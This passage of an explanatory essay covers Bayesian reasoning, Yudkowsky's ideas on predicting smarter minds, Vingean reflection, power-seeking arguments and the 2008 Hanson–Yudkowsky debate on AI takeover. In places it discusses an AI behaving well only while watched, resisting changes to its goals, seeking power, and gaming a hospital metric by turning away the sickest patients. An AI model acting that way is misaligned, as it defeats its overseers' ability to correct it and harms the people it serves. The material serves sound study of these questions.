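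This is a good defence of the theorem as a guide, but it doesn't show that a mind should always get as close to the ideal as it can. Thinking uses time and energy, which a theory of what to believe on given evidence doesn't take into account. One commenter imagined a powerful machine that vaporises the oceans to run the computers it needs to work out how to deal with humanity. Mathematics raises another difficulty, because an ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. It would never need to wonder about the millionth digit of pi, as a real mind might. Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, a later attempt to update the 2005 essay, called the Bayesian account the best available "at the time".

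### Where hypotheses come from

A second objection is that people can use the theorem to compare hypotheses but not to think of them. The doctor starts with both hypotheses, that the woman has cancer and that she doesn't. A physicist in 1850 who wanted to explain the orbit of Mercury couldn't have given any probability to general relativity, because nobody had thought of it. "Not H" includes every explanation that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody can work out how well those predict the evidence. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his tutorial that "we can't range over all possible alternative explanations". He also included an imagined question about where priors come from, which he jokingly answered with "Never ask that question."

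David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, later made this a central criticism of the LessWrong community. He argued that finding a good way to formulate a problem is often most of the work of solving it, and that probability theory is useful only afterwards. Jaynes might have agreed with the first point, since he called thinking of the right hypothesis "the highest form of creativity" and ranked it far above mathematical skill (Jaynes 1990).

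In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that gives Bayesians an answer, in principle, to the second objection. It treats every computer program that could have produced the evidence as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs higher priors, halving the prior for each extra binary digit. Nobody has to invent hypotheses, because the programs already cover every pattern a computer can produce. But the method faces the first objection in an extreme form, because no computer can carry it out. That would require a program that can work out in every case which other programs will ever finish, and no such program can exist.

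Followers of Popper go further and deny that science is about raising probabilities. Deutsch argued that "the Sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is a good explanation, while its denial explains nothing. If the quality scientists look for were a probability, the denial would have some of it too, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. This shows that being a good explanation is different from being probable. But people who have to act also need to know what is likely to be true. Someone deciding whether to switch on a machine needs to know how likely it is to kill her, and it is little help to know only that one account of its safety is a better explanation than another.

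The objection about hypotheses matters more for the Singularitarians than for most people. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky had valued greater minds because they might find arguments that nobody had thought of, which is the part of reasoning that Bayes' theorem leaves out.

### Does training help?

Bayesian reasoning is of little use if people can't learn it, and the early evidence was discouraging. Yudkowsky admits in his tutorial that people find Bayesian methods hard to learn and soon forget them. In his chapter on global risks, he describes an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once one knows it happened. Participants read about a city that hadn't hired someone to watch a drawbridge. Of those told only what the city had known, 24 per cent thought a flood was likely enough to require precautions. Of those also told that a flood had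 happened, 57 per cent thought the city negligent. Researchers told a third group about the flood and warned them to avoid hindsight bias, but 56 per cent still thought the city negligent.

Presenting a problem differently can work better than a warning. When researchers gave doctors the mammogram problem as numbers of women instead of percentages, 46 per cent got it right.

The best evidence that training can help came later, from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead. The project competed in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, then asked them all for probabilities of real events. The training took less than an hour and taught volunteers, among other things, to start from the record of similar cases and to watch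 for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that it improved accuracy, measured by a score based on squared errors, by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years.

The trial is strong evidence because it assigned the training at random and checked the forecasts against what happened. The improvement was modest, but large for an hour of training. However, the course taught several things besides Bayesian reasoning, so the trial can't show how much Bayes' theorem contributed. Most questions also had answers within a year, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes, whereas the Singularitarians were trying to predict a much more distant event that they would see at most once.

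The evidence for the community's own training is weaker. The Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of Yudkowsky's institute, runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Participants surveyed before a workshop and again about a year later reported modest improvements, for example in life satisfaction. But the follow-up had no comparison group, and because people often sign up for a workshop when they are dissatisfied, many would have felt better a year later anyway. Greater life satisfaction also doesn't show that participants' beliefs became more accurate.

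Scoring has since made it possible to compare people with machines. The news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* counts this as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

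These results support Yudkowsky's idea that one standard can apply to both kinds of mind, since anyone can compare the scores without understanding how either made its forecasts. They don't show that an intelligent machine has to calculate with Bayes' theorem. The systems learned mostly from human writing, and nobody programmed them to use the theorem.

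## Predicting results without predicting actions

People can score a machine's forecasts without knowing how it made them. In the autumn of 2008, Yudkowsky argued that they can also predict what a smarter mind will achieve without knowing what it will do along the way. This became the community's main answer to the unknowability claim, whose exact form he had worked out a year earlier.

### Three schools

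MIRI (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, published Yudkowsky's essay "Three Major Singularity Schools" on its blog in September. He was annoyed that people were mixing several ideas into "Singularity paste", so he separated them and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, Smart |
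| Event horizon | Smarter minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict them, so the future after they appear is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other of similar size, until physical limits stop the process | Good, Yudkowsky |

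The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extrapolates the steady growth in computing power to predict what the world will be like in 2099. If superhuman machines appear before then, the forecast contradicts both the event-horizon school, which holds that nobody can predict what such machines will do, and the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to depart from the earlier trend.

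Bostrom had made a similar division in 1998. Yudkowsky added the reasoning behind the event-horizon view, which he illustrated with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself, so anyone who plays worse must sometimes fail to predict it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, gives the same argument and limits it to games and problems too complicated for perfect play. The argument doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because most adults already know the best moves and no machine can surprise them by playing better.

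A reader of that entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle is therefore about what people can foresee unaided in the time they have.

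The argument is sound, but it applies only to the moves. Yudkowsky disputed the event-horizon school's inference from "nobody can predict what it will do" to "nobody can predict what will happen".

Both sides of this dispute owed something to science fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky was writing a story about a physical effect that brought about particular outcomes without thinking or evolving. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he credits the story with finally freeing him from the habit of imagining every mind as an improved human one, so that he could consider what a process brings about without asking what it would be like to be that process.

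### The champion and the airport

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, from October 2008, begins by asking what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than his opponent, a lesser grandmaster called "Mr. G". This is a puzzle because Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would choose the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both.

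He answered that he expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, though he can't say which one. His belief is a real prediction because it would be wrong if the game ended in any of the vast number of positions in which Mr. G wins or draws.

He also gave an everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads.

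This is an unusual way to predict something. Astronomers predict where a planet will be by calculating its path from its current position. The passenger can't calculate the route, but can predict the destination without even knowing where the journey began.

One reader objected that nobody can work out how a ball will bounce around a pinball machine, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Other readers replied, convincingly, that if you know the chance of each bounce, you can work out that the ball will fall without supposing that it wants anything. To predict that Kasparov will win, you also need to know that he is trying to. A ball also never climbs a slope in order to fall further later, whereas a chess player may give up a queen to win the game, and a driver who finds a road closed will go the long way round.

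Another reader thought there was nothing strange to explain. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to maintain it. He seems right, and his example strengthens Yudkowsky's case by showing how ordinary this kind of prediction is. It also shows that the prediction depends on knowing the goal, which anyone can read off a thermostat's dial.

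### Putting a number on "better"

Chess players have a precise way to make predictions like the one about Kasparov. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that gives each player a rating based on past results. Let *D* be a player's rating minus the opponent's. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Against a grandmaster rated 2451, *D* is 400, so

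E = 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹) = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91

Over 100 games he should score about 91 points. The formula doesn't predict whether that will come from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. It contains nothing about openings, tactics or any other feature of chess, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could use it.

But the ratings are calculated from past games, so a newcomer has none, and in 2008 no superintelligence had yet competed with humanity. The formula also assumes an ordinary game in which both players start on equal terms. If Kasparov began without his queen, his grandmaster opponent would be the favourite. In 1998 More had made a similar point, arguing that a superintelligence would at first need other people's money and cooperation.

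### Surprising moves

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky compares playing chess against Kasparov with playing against a computer that imitates him. Before each move, Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky is exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and has a reasonable chance against the computer.

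The difference builds up over a game. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 2 per cent to moves that are in fact disastrous, because he can't see what is wrong with them. Kasparov can see it and avoids them. The computer has a 2 per cent chance of playing one each time, and over 40 moves the chance that it makes at least one such blunder is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for when people become less sure what an agent will do as they become more sure of the result. This happens because people can't trace all the consequences of each move. Someone who could trace them would work out the result of a chess game from the moves, without considering what Kasparov wants.

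A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. If Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, Yudkowsky should suspect that Kasparov saw something he missed, and become more confident of losing. If the computer makes the same move, the move is probably just bad.

A commenter pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, and that the more foolish its moves look, the surer you become that you will win. Unpredictability alone is therefore not a sign of intelligence. To interpret a surprising move correctly, you already need some evidence of the opponent's skill. If strong players make a strange-looking sacrifice in 1 per cent of games and beginners make it in 10 per cent, and you know nothing else about your opponent, the sacrifice favours "beginner" by 10 to 1.

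This matters more outside chess. If a new machine tells its operators to shut down a power station for no reason they can see, it may have detected a danger that they missed, or it may be broken. People who had already decided that it was superintelligent would take the order as further evidence of its intelligence and, if they were wrong, would be unlikely to find out.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky also wanted to measure how strongly a mind steers events. He first described his method in September 2008, in a post called *Optimization*, and returned to it in October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You rank all the possible outcomes from the mind's point of view, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimization power, in bits, is the negative logarithm of that share:

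power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the mind achieves the best, the share of outcomes at least that good is 1/1,024 and the power is 10 bits. If it achieves the fourth best, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the power is 8 bits. An outcome in the middle of the ranking gives only 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million.

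The measure generalizes the prediction that "Kasparov will win somehow." Someone who knows what a mind prefers, and thinks it can exert 10 bits in a given situation, should expect a result in the top 1/1,024 of its ranking, without needing to predict the actions that lead there.

The number of bits depends on what we would expect to happen if nobody were steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of proposals like Yudkowsky's, makes this explicit by starting from a default set of probabilities. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes would happen half the time anyway, achieving it shows 1 bit of power rather than 10.

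The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a more serious objection in his comments on Yudkowsky's September 2008 post *Optimization*. He argued that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. If a trillion points lie on a smooth hill, a very simple program that always steps uphill will reach the highest one and so score about 40 bits, yet nobody would call it a powerful mind. On rough ground with many false peaks, a far cleverer program might fail to find a much bigger target.

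Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem, the power exerted in solving it and the intelligence of the solver are separate. In the same post, he had suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. This is why he called evolution stupid, even though it has produced butterflies, which no engineer has done. In October he added that an intelligent mind must be able to optimize efficiently in many domains.

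His reply protects the definition, but Legg's example still shows a limit on its use. The hill-climbing program's 40 bits measure how well it did on that hill, but they don't predict how well it would do on rough ground. To forecast what a superintelligence will achieve, people need to know how powerful it will be in situations it has never faced, and they can't be certain of that from its past scores.

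### Finding out what a mind wants

The measure also depends on how the mind ranks outcomes. In the first comment on *Optimization*, Hanson noted that without some limit on what preferences a mind might have, any behaviour could count as pursuing some preference. *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a later discussion of another October post, includes the same complaint, that every process then becomes an optimizer of something.

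Thirty coin tosses can come out in about a billion ways. Whatever sequence appears, someone could say that a mind wanted exactly that one and credit it with 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky answered that supposing a mind is useful only if it helps predict what comes next. One should use the early evidence to guess what the mind wants and how powerful it is, then test the guess on later evidence. In this example, the guess has value only if the next thirty tosses repeat the same sequence. He added that most things people find it useful to call optimizers keep the same preferences for much longer than it takes to observe them.

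Watching a mind to learn what it wants works well for chess players, animals and people, because one can watch them for a long time. It helps much less with a mind that may act decisively before anyone has learned what it wants. A mind that knew people were watching could also behave as they hoped until they stopped watching.

A commenter called Roko made an objection closer to Vinge's original concern. A car-maker can describe the car he wants, but people trying to bring about the Singularity lack the concepts to describe the world it would lead to. Yudkowsky replied that people now dig deep underground for heat to light their homes. Candle-makers never suspected that such a source existed, but they wanted the same result.

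The reply works as long as the goal stays the same, since a candle-maker would recognise a lit room. Roko answered that he was talking about new goals. Most of what adults care about, he wrote, such as fine literature, can't be expressed in a three-year-old's concepts. The child can't predict the results of her adult choices by assuming that she will want the same things and get them more efficiently. Yudkowsky had allowed that a mind with new concepts might have to restate its basic values in terms of them. It may then be hard to tell whether the mind has kept its values or replaced them.

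### Trusting a smarter successor

Yudkowsky (2005) had already written on SL4, in *Technical definitions of FAI*, that he wanted people to have a well-tested model of a superintelligence before they switched it on. The model had to put essentially all of its probability on outcomes in which the machine stayed friendly, but it didn't have to predict what the machine would do.

A machine that redesigns itself makes this standard very hard to meet. Suppose each new version has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the previous version's goals. After 100 versions, the chance that the original goals survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, each step has to be about 99.99 per cent reliable. Because every version is smarter than its designer, the designer can't approve its future actions one by one.

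Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute called this the problem of Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how the first machine in such a series could reason reliably about the later ones. People had already solved an easy case with Deep Blue. As the Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* explains, Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible moves, and could conclude from this that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. They could have known this before it played a game, so knowing how a mind is designed can sometimes replace a track record. But they had written the search themselves. The strongest chess programs now judge positions with networks that learn from millions of games, and their makers can't read the learned rules in the same way.

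Fallenstein and Soares were interested in a machine that wants as much certainty as possible. Suppose it follows the rule "take an action only after proving that the action is safe", and is thinking of building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions, but it might hope to reason like this:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
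2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The second step fails if both machines use the same rules of proof, because the first machine could establish it only by proving that everything its own rules prove is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A machine using such rules can prove "if this statement can be proved, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. A machine that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

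The machine can still prove that a successor with weaker rules of proof is trustworthy. But that successor could trust only an even weaker one, and so on, when the goal was to build better and better reasoners. Relaxing the rules carelessly leads to a different failure, which the institute's researchers called the procrastination paradox. A machine has to press a button at some point, but each version trusts the next to do it, so no version ever does.

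Houston complained to the Extropians in 1997 that people can defend reason only by using reason. Löb's theorem expresses a version of that complaint mathematically, but it concerns proof and doesn't stop anyone from being very confident in arithmetic, as nearly everyone is. The entry for Yudkowsky's post "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself" in *Less Wrong 2008 Articles Summaries* concludes that people should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, not because it is theirs. A machine could likewise accept high confidence in its successor instead of proof, but then the small chance of error at each step would add up again.

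Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat this as part of a larger gap in the theory of rational choice. In the usual theory, the reasoner stands outside the world, like someone playing a video game, and can model all of it. A real mind is part of the world it is thinking about, so its model has to fit inside that world, and the mind has to reason about itself as one more object there.

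Computer scientists have a more practical idea. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that whenever a program changes itself, the change should come with a proof that it preserves certain properties. This could help people supervise such a program, because they could rely on a proof checker that the program isn't allowed to alter. They would still have to decide which properties are worth preserving.

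### When nobody knows the goal

To predict the outcome, the airport passenger has to know that the friend is driving to the airport, and the chess fan has to know that Kasparov wants to win. Success in chess is also easy to recognise, because the rules define checkmate. People may not know a superintelligence's goals or be able to recognise when it has achieved them. If Bostrom was right that intelligence doesn't determine goals, nobody can infer a machine's goals just from knowing that it is extremely clever.

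Chess is also a safe example because the program can only surprise its opponent with chess moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world would not be limited in this way, and its opponents might not realise that some of its options existed.

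People can still predict something about a mind whose goals they don't know. Yudkowsky wrote that if engineers found an alien machine in space with superconducting cables, they could recognise the cables as an excellent way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Nearly every large project needs energy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists other things that would help with many different goals, including resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping options open. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips would also want to stop people from changing its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did. Most of these aims can be seen as kinds of power.

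The prediction that a superintelligence will seek power may be the most useful one available about an unknown mind, and it is worrying. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad's critique of attempts to prove the prediction mathematically, describes the usual reasoning as having two parts. The first is that a wide variety of agents will find power useful, and the second is that they will *therefore* pursue it. The second does not follow from the first. Plenty of people would find a seat in parliament useful but never stand for election, because they would have to give up too much of what they want. "Power" also covers many different things. A machine that wants to do one enormous calculation needs electricity, while one that wants to be left alone may need only a good hiding place. Without knowing more about a superintelligence's goal, people can expect that it will want some resources,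 but they can't predict which ones, how many, or what it would do to get them.

A mind's beliefs are easier to predict than its choices. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of training AIs to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. However they work, all the good ones will expect blue, grey or black, because their predictions are corrected against the same sky. Nothing similar pushes all minds towards the same goals, so two superintelligences could agree about every fact and still steer the world in opposite directions.

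### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day, far too soon for anyone to have read it all. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

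The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. But the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's final checker, called the kernel, is deliberately small so that people can examine it instead of the proof. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

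A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes a given statement, so someone also has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Here people had already done that. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement is much shorter than the proof, and any specialist can read it. Mathematicians had also been adding the surrounding theory by hand. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where they spent five days, eight hours a day, on the remaining pieces of a proof of the prime number theorem, an older result about how common primes are. Other people can reuse those pieces in later proofs.

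Sullivan told Yudkowsky in 1996 that people would be able to comprehend what superhuman minds invented, and Yudkowsky doubted it. The Riemann proof shows a third possibility, that people can know a result is correct, as certainly as they know anything in mathematics, before any of them comprehends the whole proof. They may comprehend it soon, too. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. At ten seconds a line, the shorter one would take less than four weeks to read, though reading a line doesn't mean understanding why it is there.

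Yudkowsky's knowledge about Kasparov was somewhat different, because he could say before the game who would probably win. Nobody knew beforehand that Claude would succeed, or even that the hypothesis was true. But mathematicians did know that any proof Lean accepted would be correct, however strange it looked. That guarantee doesn't depend on the prover's track record or intentions.

This kind of prediction also depends on having a goal that fits in a short formal statement, and few goals do. Suppose a hospital asks a superintelligence to raise the share of its patients who survive. A program can easily check that figure, but the machine could raise it by turning away the sickest people. The directors could forbid this, but they would also have to anticipate every other way to raise the figure without helping anyone, including ways that only a smarter mind would find. The Riemann hypothesis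 doesn't have this problem, because a proof of the formal statement is all that mathematicians were asking for. In 2005 Yudkowsky wanted nearly all the probability to fall on friendly outcomes, but nobody has written a definition of "friendly" that a program could check.

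## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog about human bias, and both thought people should update their beliefs according to probability theory. That November and December they argued on the blog about whether a single AI could suddenly improve itself enough to take over the world. They disagreed about as much at the end as at the start, although both knew a theorem implying that perfectly rational people in their position could not have kept disagreeing.

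*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Hanson began by listing what they agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risks would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They also agreed that programmers could create it either by writing the AI themselves or by emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to run.

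Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one hand-written AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the probability below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

### Hanson's outside view

Hanson preferred the outside view, which means forecasting a case from similar past cases instead of its inner workings. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. If they instead add up the time for each job, they will probably forget to allow for delays.

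In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that June, Hanson applied this method to human history, dividing it into eras of fairly steady growth.

| Era | What he measured | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Population | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | Farming population | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
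| Industry | World output | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

The first doubling time is a rough estimate. Hanson assumed that the population grew from 10,000 to 4 million over 2 million years, which is between eight and nine doublings.

He then asked what another jump of this kind would look like. If growth sped up by between 60 and 250 times again, the new doubling time would be between

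15 years / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

and

15 years / 60 = 3 months

The article gives "a week to a month", which is faster than its own figures imply. Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so another jump might already be overdue. A comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains put the next jump at around 2075.

Hanson guessed that brain emulations would cause the jump, because human labour earns about two-thirds of all income in rich countries and emulations would be cheap to copy. He expected growth to speed up across the whole economy rather than in one machine. Farming and industry had spread to many groups because useful knowledge leaked out, and he expected knowledge of AI to leak too.

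Two jumps are very few to forecast from, and it would hardly be surprising if the third were 10 or 1,000 times as fast. Hanson partly allowed for this, telling Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### Yudkowsky's reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for projects like remodelling a kitchen, but he argued in *The Weak Inside View* that it fails when the causes behind a past pattern have changed. He thought people then have to work out how the new causes would operate, and should draw only rough conclusions, and only where the reasons strongly favour one side.

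Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend, and they all thought at about the same speed. He expected progress to speed up if minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, though he declined to say by how much. He said he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't.

A reader replied that engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next, yet the doubling time hadn't shortened because the problems also got harder. This shows that better tools don't guarantee faster progress, but it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's case, because the engineers still thought at human speed. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew no systematic way to resolve the disagreement.

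He also described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the radiation settles at a steady level, and if it is above 1, the radiation keeps growing. The team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. Fermi correctly calculated that after the next pull it would keep growing, though the earlier pulls alone suggested it would level off again. With *k* at just 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes.

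For an AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) attributes to Hanson roughly the view that *k* will stay slightly above 1, as in today's economy. Yudkowsky expected *k* to go far above 1, because an AI could use its gains to enlarge and redesign its own mind, which people have never been able to do. But he conceded that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium. The reactor therefore shows that a trend can hide a threshold, but gives no reason to think that AI has one.

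### Which past events are similar?

A forecaster using the outside view has to decide which past cases count as similar. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky mocked careless choices by citing Plato's Socrates, who reasons that death must lead back to life because sleeping leads to waking. Yudkowsky thought the only events comparable to a self-improving AI were the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain. When Hanson grouped brains, farming, industry and AI as "singularities", Yudkowsky complained that this grouping nearly settled the question.

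Hanson answered that similarity depends on the purpose. A hammer resembles a mask if you want something to hang on the wall, but not if you want to know how hard it hits. He trusted economists' concepts for forecasting growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. Yudkowsky replied that economists' concepts had been tested only on human beings.

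Hanson and Yudkowsky each found a weakness in the other's method. The economic concepts Hanson relied on may well fail for minds that can rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky's concepts had hardly any record of successful forecasts, so readers had to judge them mostly by how convincing they sounded.

### Douglas Engelbart

The two methods conflicted most clearly over Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Engelbart was the closest real example Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

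Engelbart's team still didn't take over anything, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, not just a few brilliant insights. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AIs to do what the team couldn't.

Yudkowsky answered that the gains from Engelbart's tools were limited in two ways. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the writer still has to think of them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be 2 per cent. His team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a company produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 per cent more productive adds 0.5 per cent to the total. An AI that did the thinking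 itself might avoid both limits.

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's explanations are both plausible, and both imply that Engelbart would fail, so his failure is not evidence for one over the other. The case would have been better evidence if Engelbart had automated the research itself.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that certain ideal reasoners cannot "agree to disagree". His theorem assumes that:

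- they have the same prior beliefs, so they would believe the same thing if they had the same information;
- they both update perfectly by Bayes' theorem;
- their present opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Their opinions must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) applied this result to ordinary arguments and thanked Finney and Yudkowsky for their help. Econlib quotes a description of a person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

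Suppose a bag holds two coins. One lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. Ann and Ben draw one without knowing which, so each gives a probability of 50 per cent to its being the heads-heavy coin. Ann privately tosses it once and gets heads, which raises her probability to 67 per cent, or odds of 2 to 1. Ben privately tosses it twice and gets two tails, which lowers his to 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. They tell each other only their percentages. Each can now work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with their own:

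2/1 × 1/4 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33 per cent, so they agree, though neither has described a single toss. Because Ben had more evidence, they haven't settled on the midpoint of about 43 per cent.

Ann and Ben would no longer agree if an assumption failed. If Ben had started at 10 per cent because he thought the draw was unfair, he would end at about 5 per cent while Ann ended at 33. If Ann thought Ben had a bad memory, she might treat his evidence as only half as strong and end at 50 per cent while Ben ended at 33.

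This lack of trust is probably the main reason Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't converge. Each thought the other was using a poor method for this question, so neither treated the other's probability as a reliable summary of evidence. They may also have had different priors about how minds improve. Their opinions also weren't fully common knowledge. Near the end of the debate, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's vision of the future, and Yudkowsky said the summary didn't represent his views "even poorly".

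Yudkowsky recognised the danger in distrusting an opponent. He listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the opponent's arguments are plainly wrong, the opponent hasn't taken one's own arguments into account, and the opponent is overconfident. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists. He advised being wary of such excuses unless even onlookers could clearly see that they applied, which was not the case in this debate.

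### Finney's case for deference

Hal Finney had offered a simpler way to settle disagreements. In 2007 he argued on Overcoming Bias that on most questions the average opinion of informed people is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgement. Individual errors partly cancel out in an average. People who reject the average usually believe they have seen something others missed, but most of those who are wrong to reject it believe this too.

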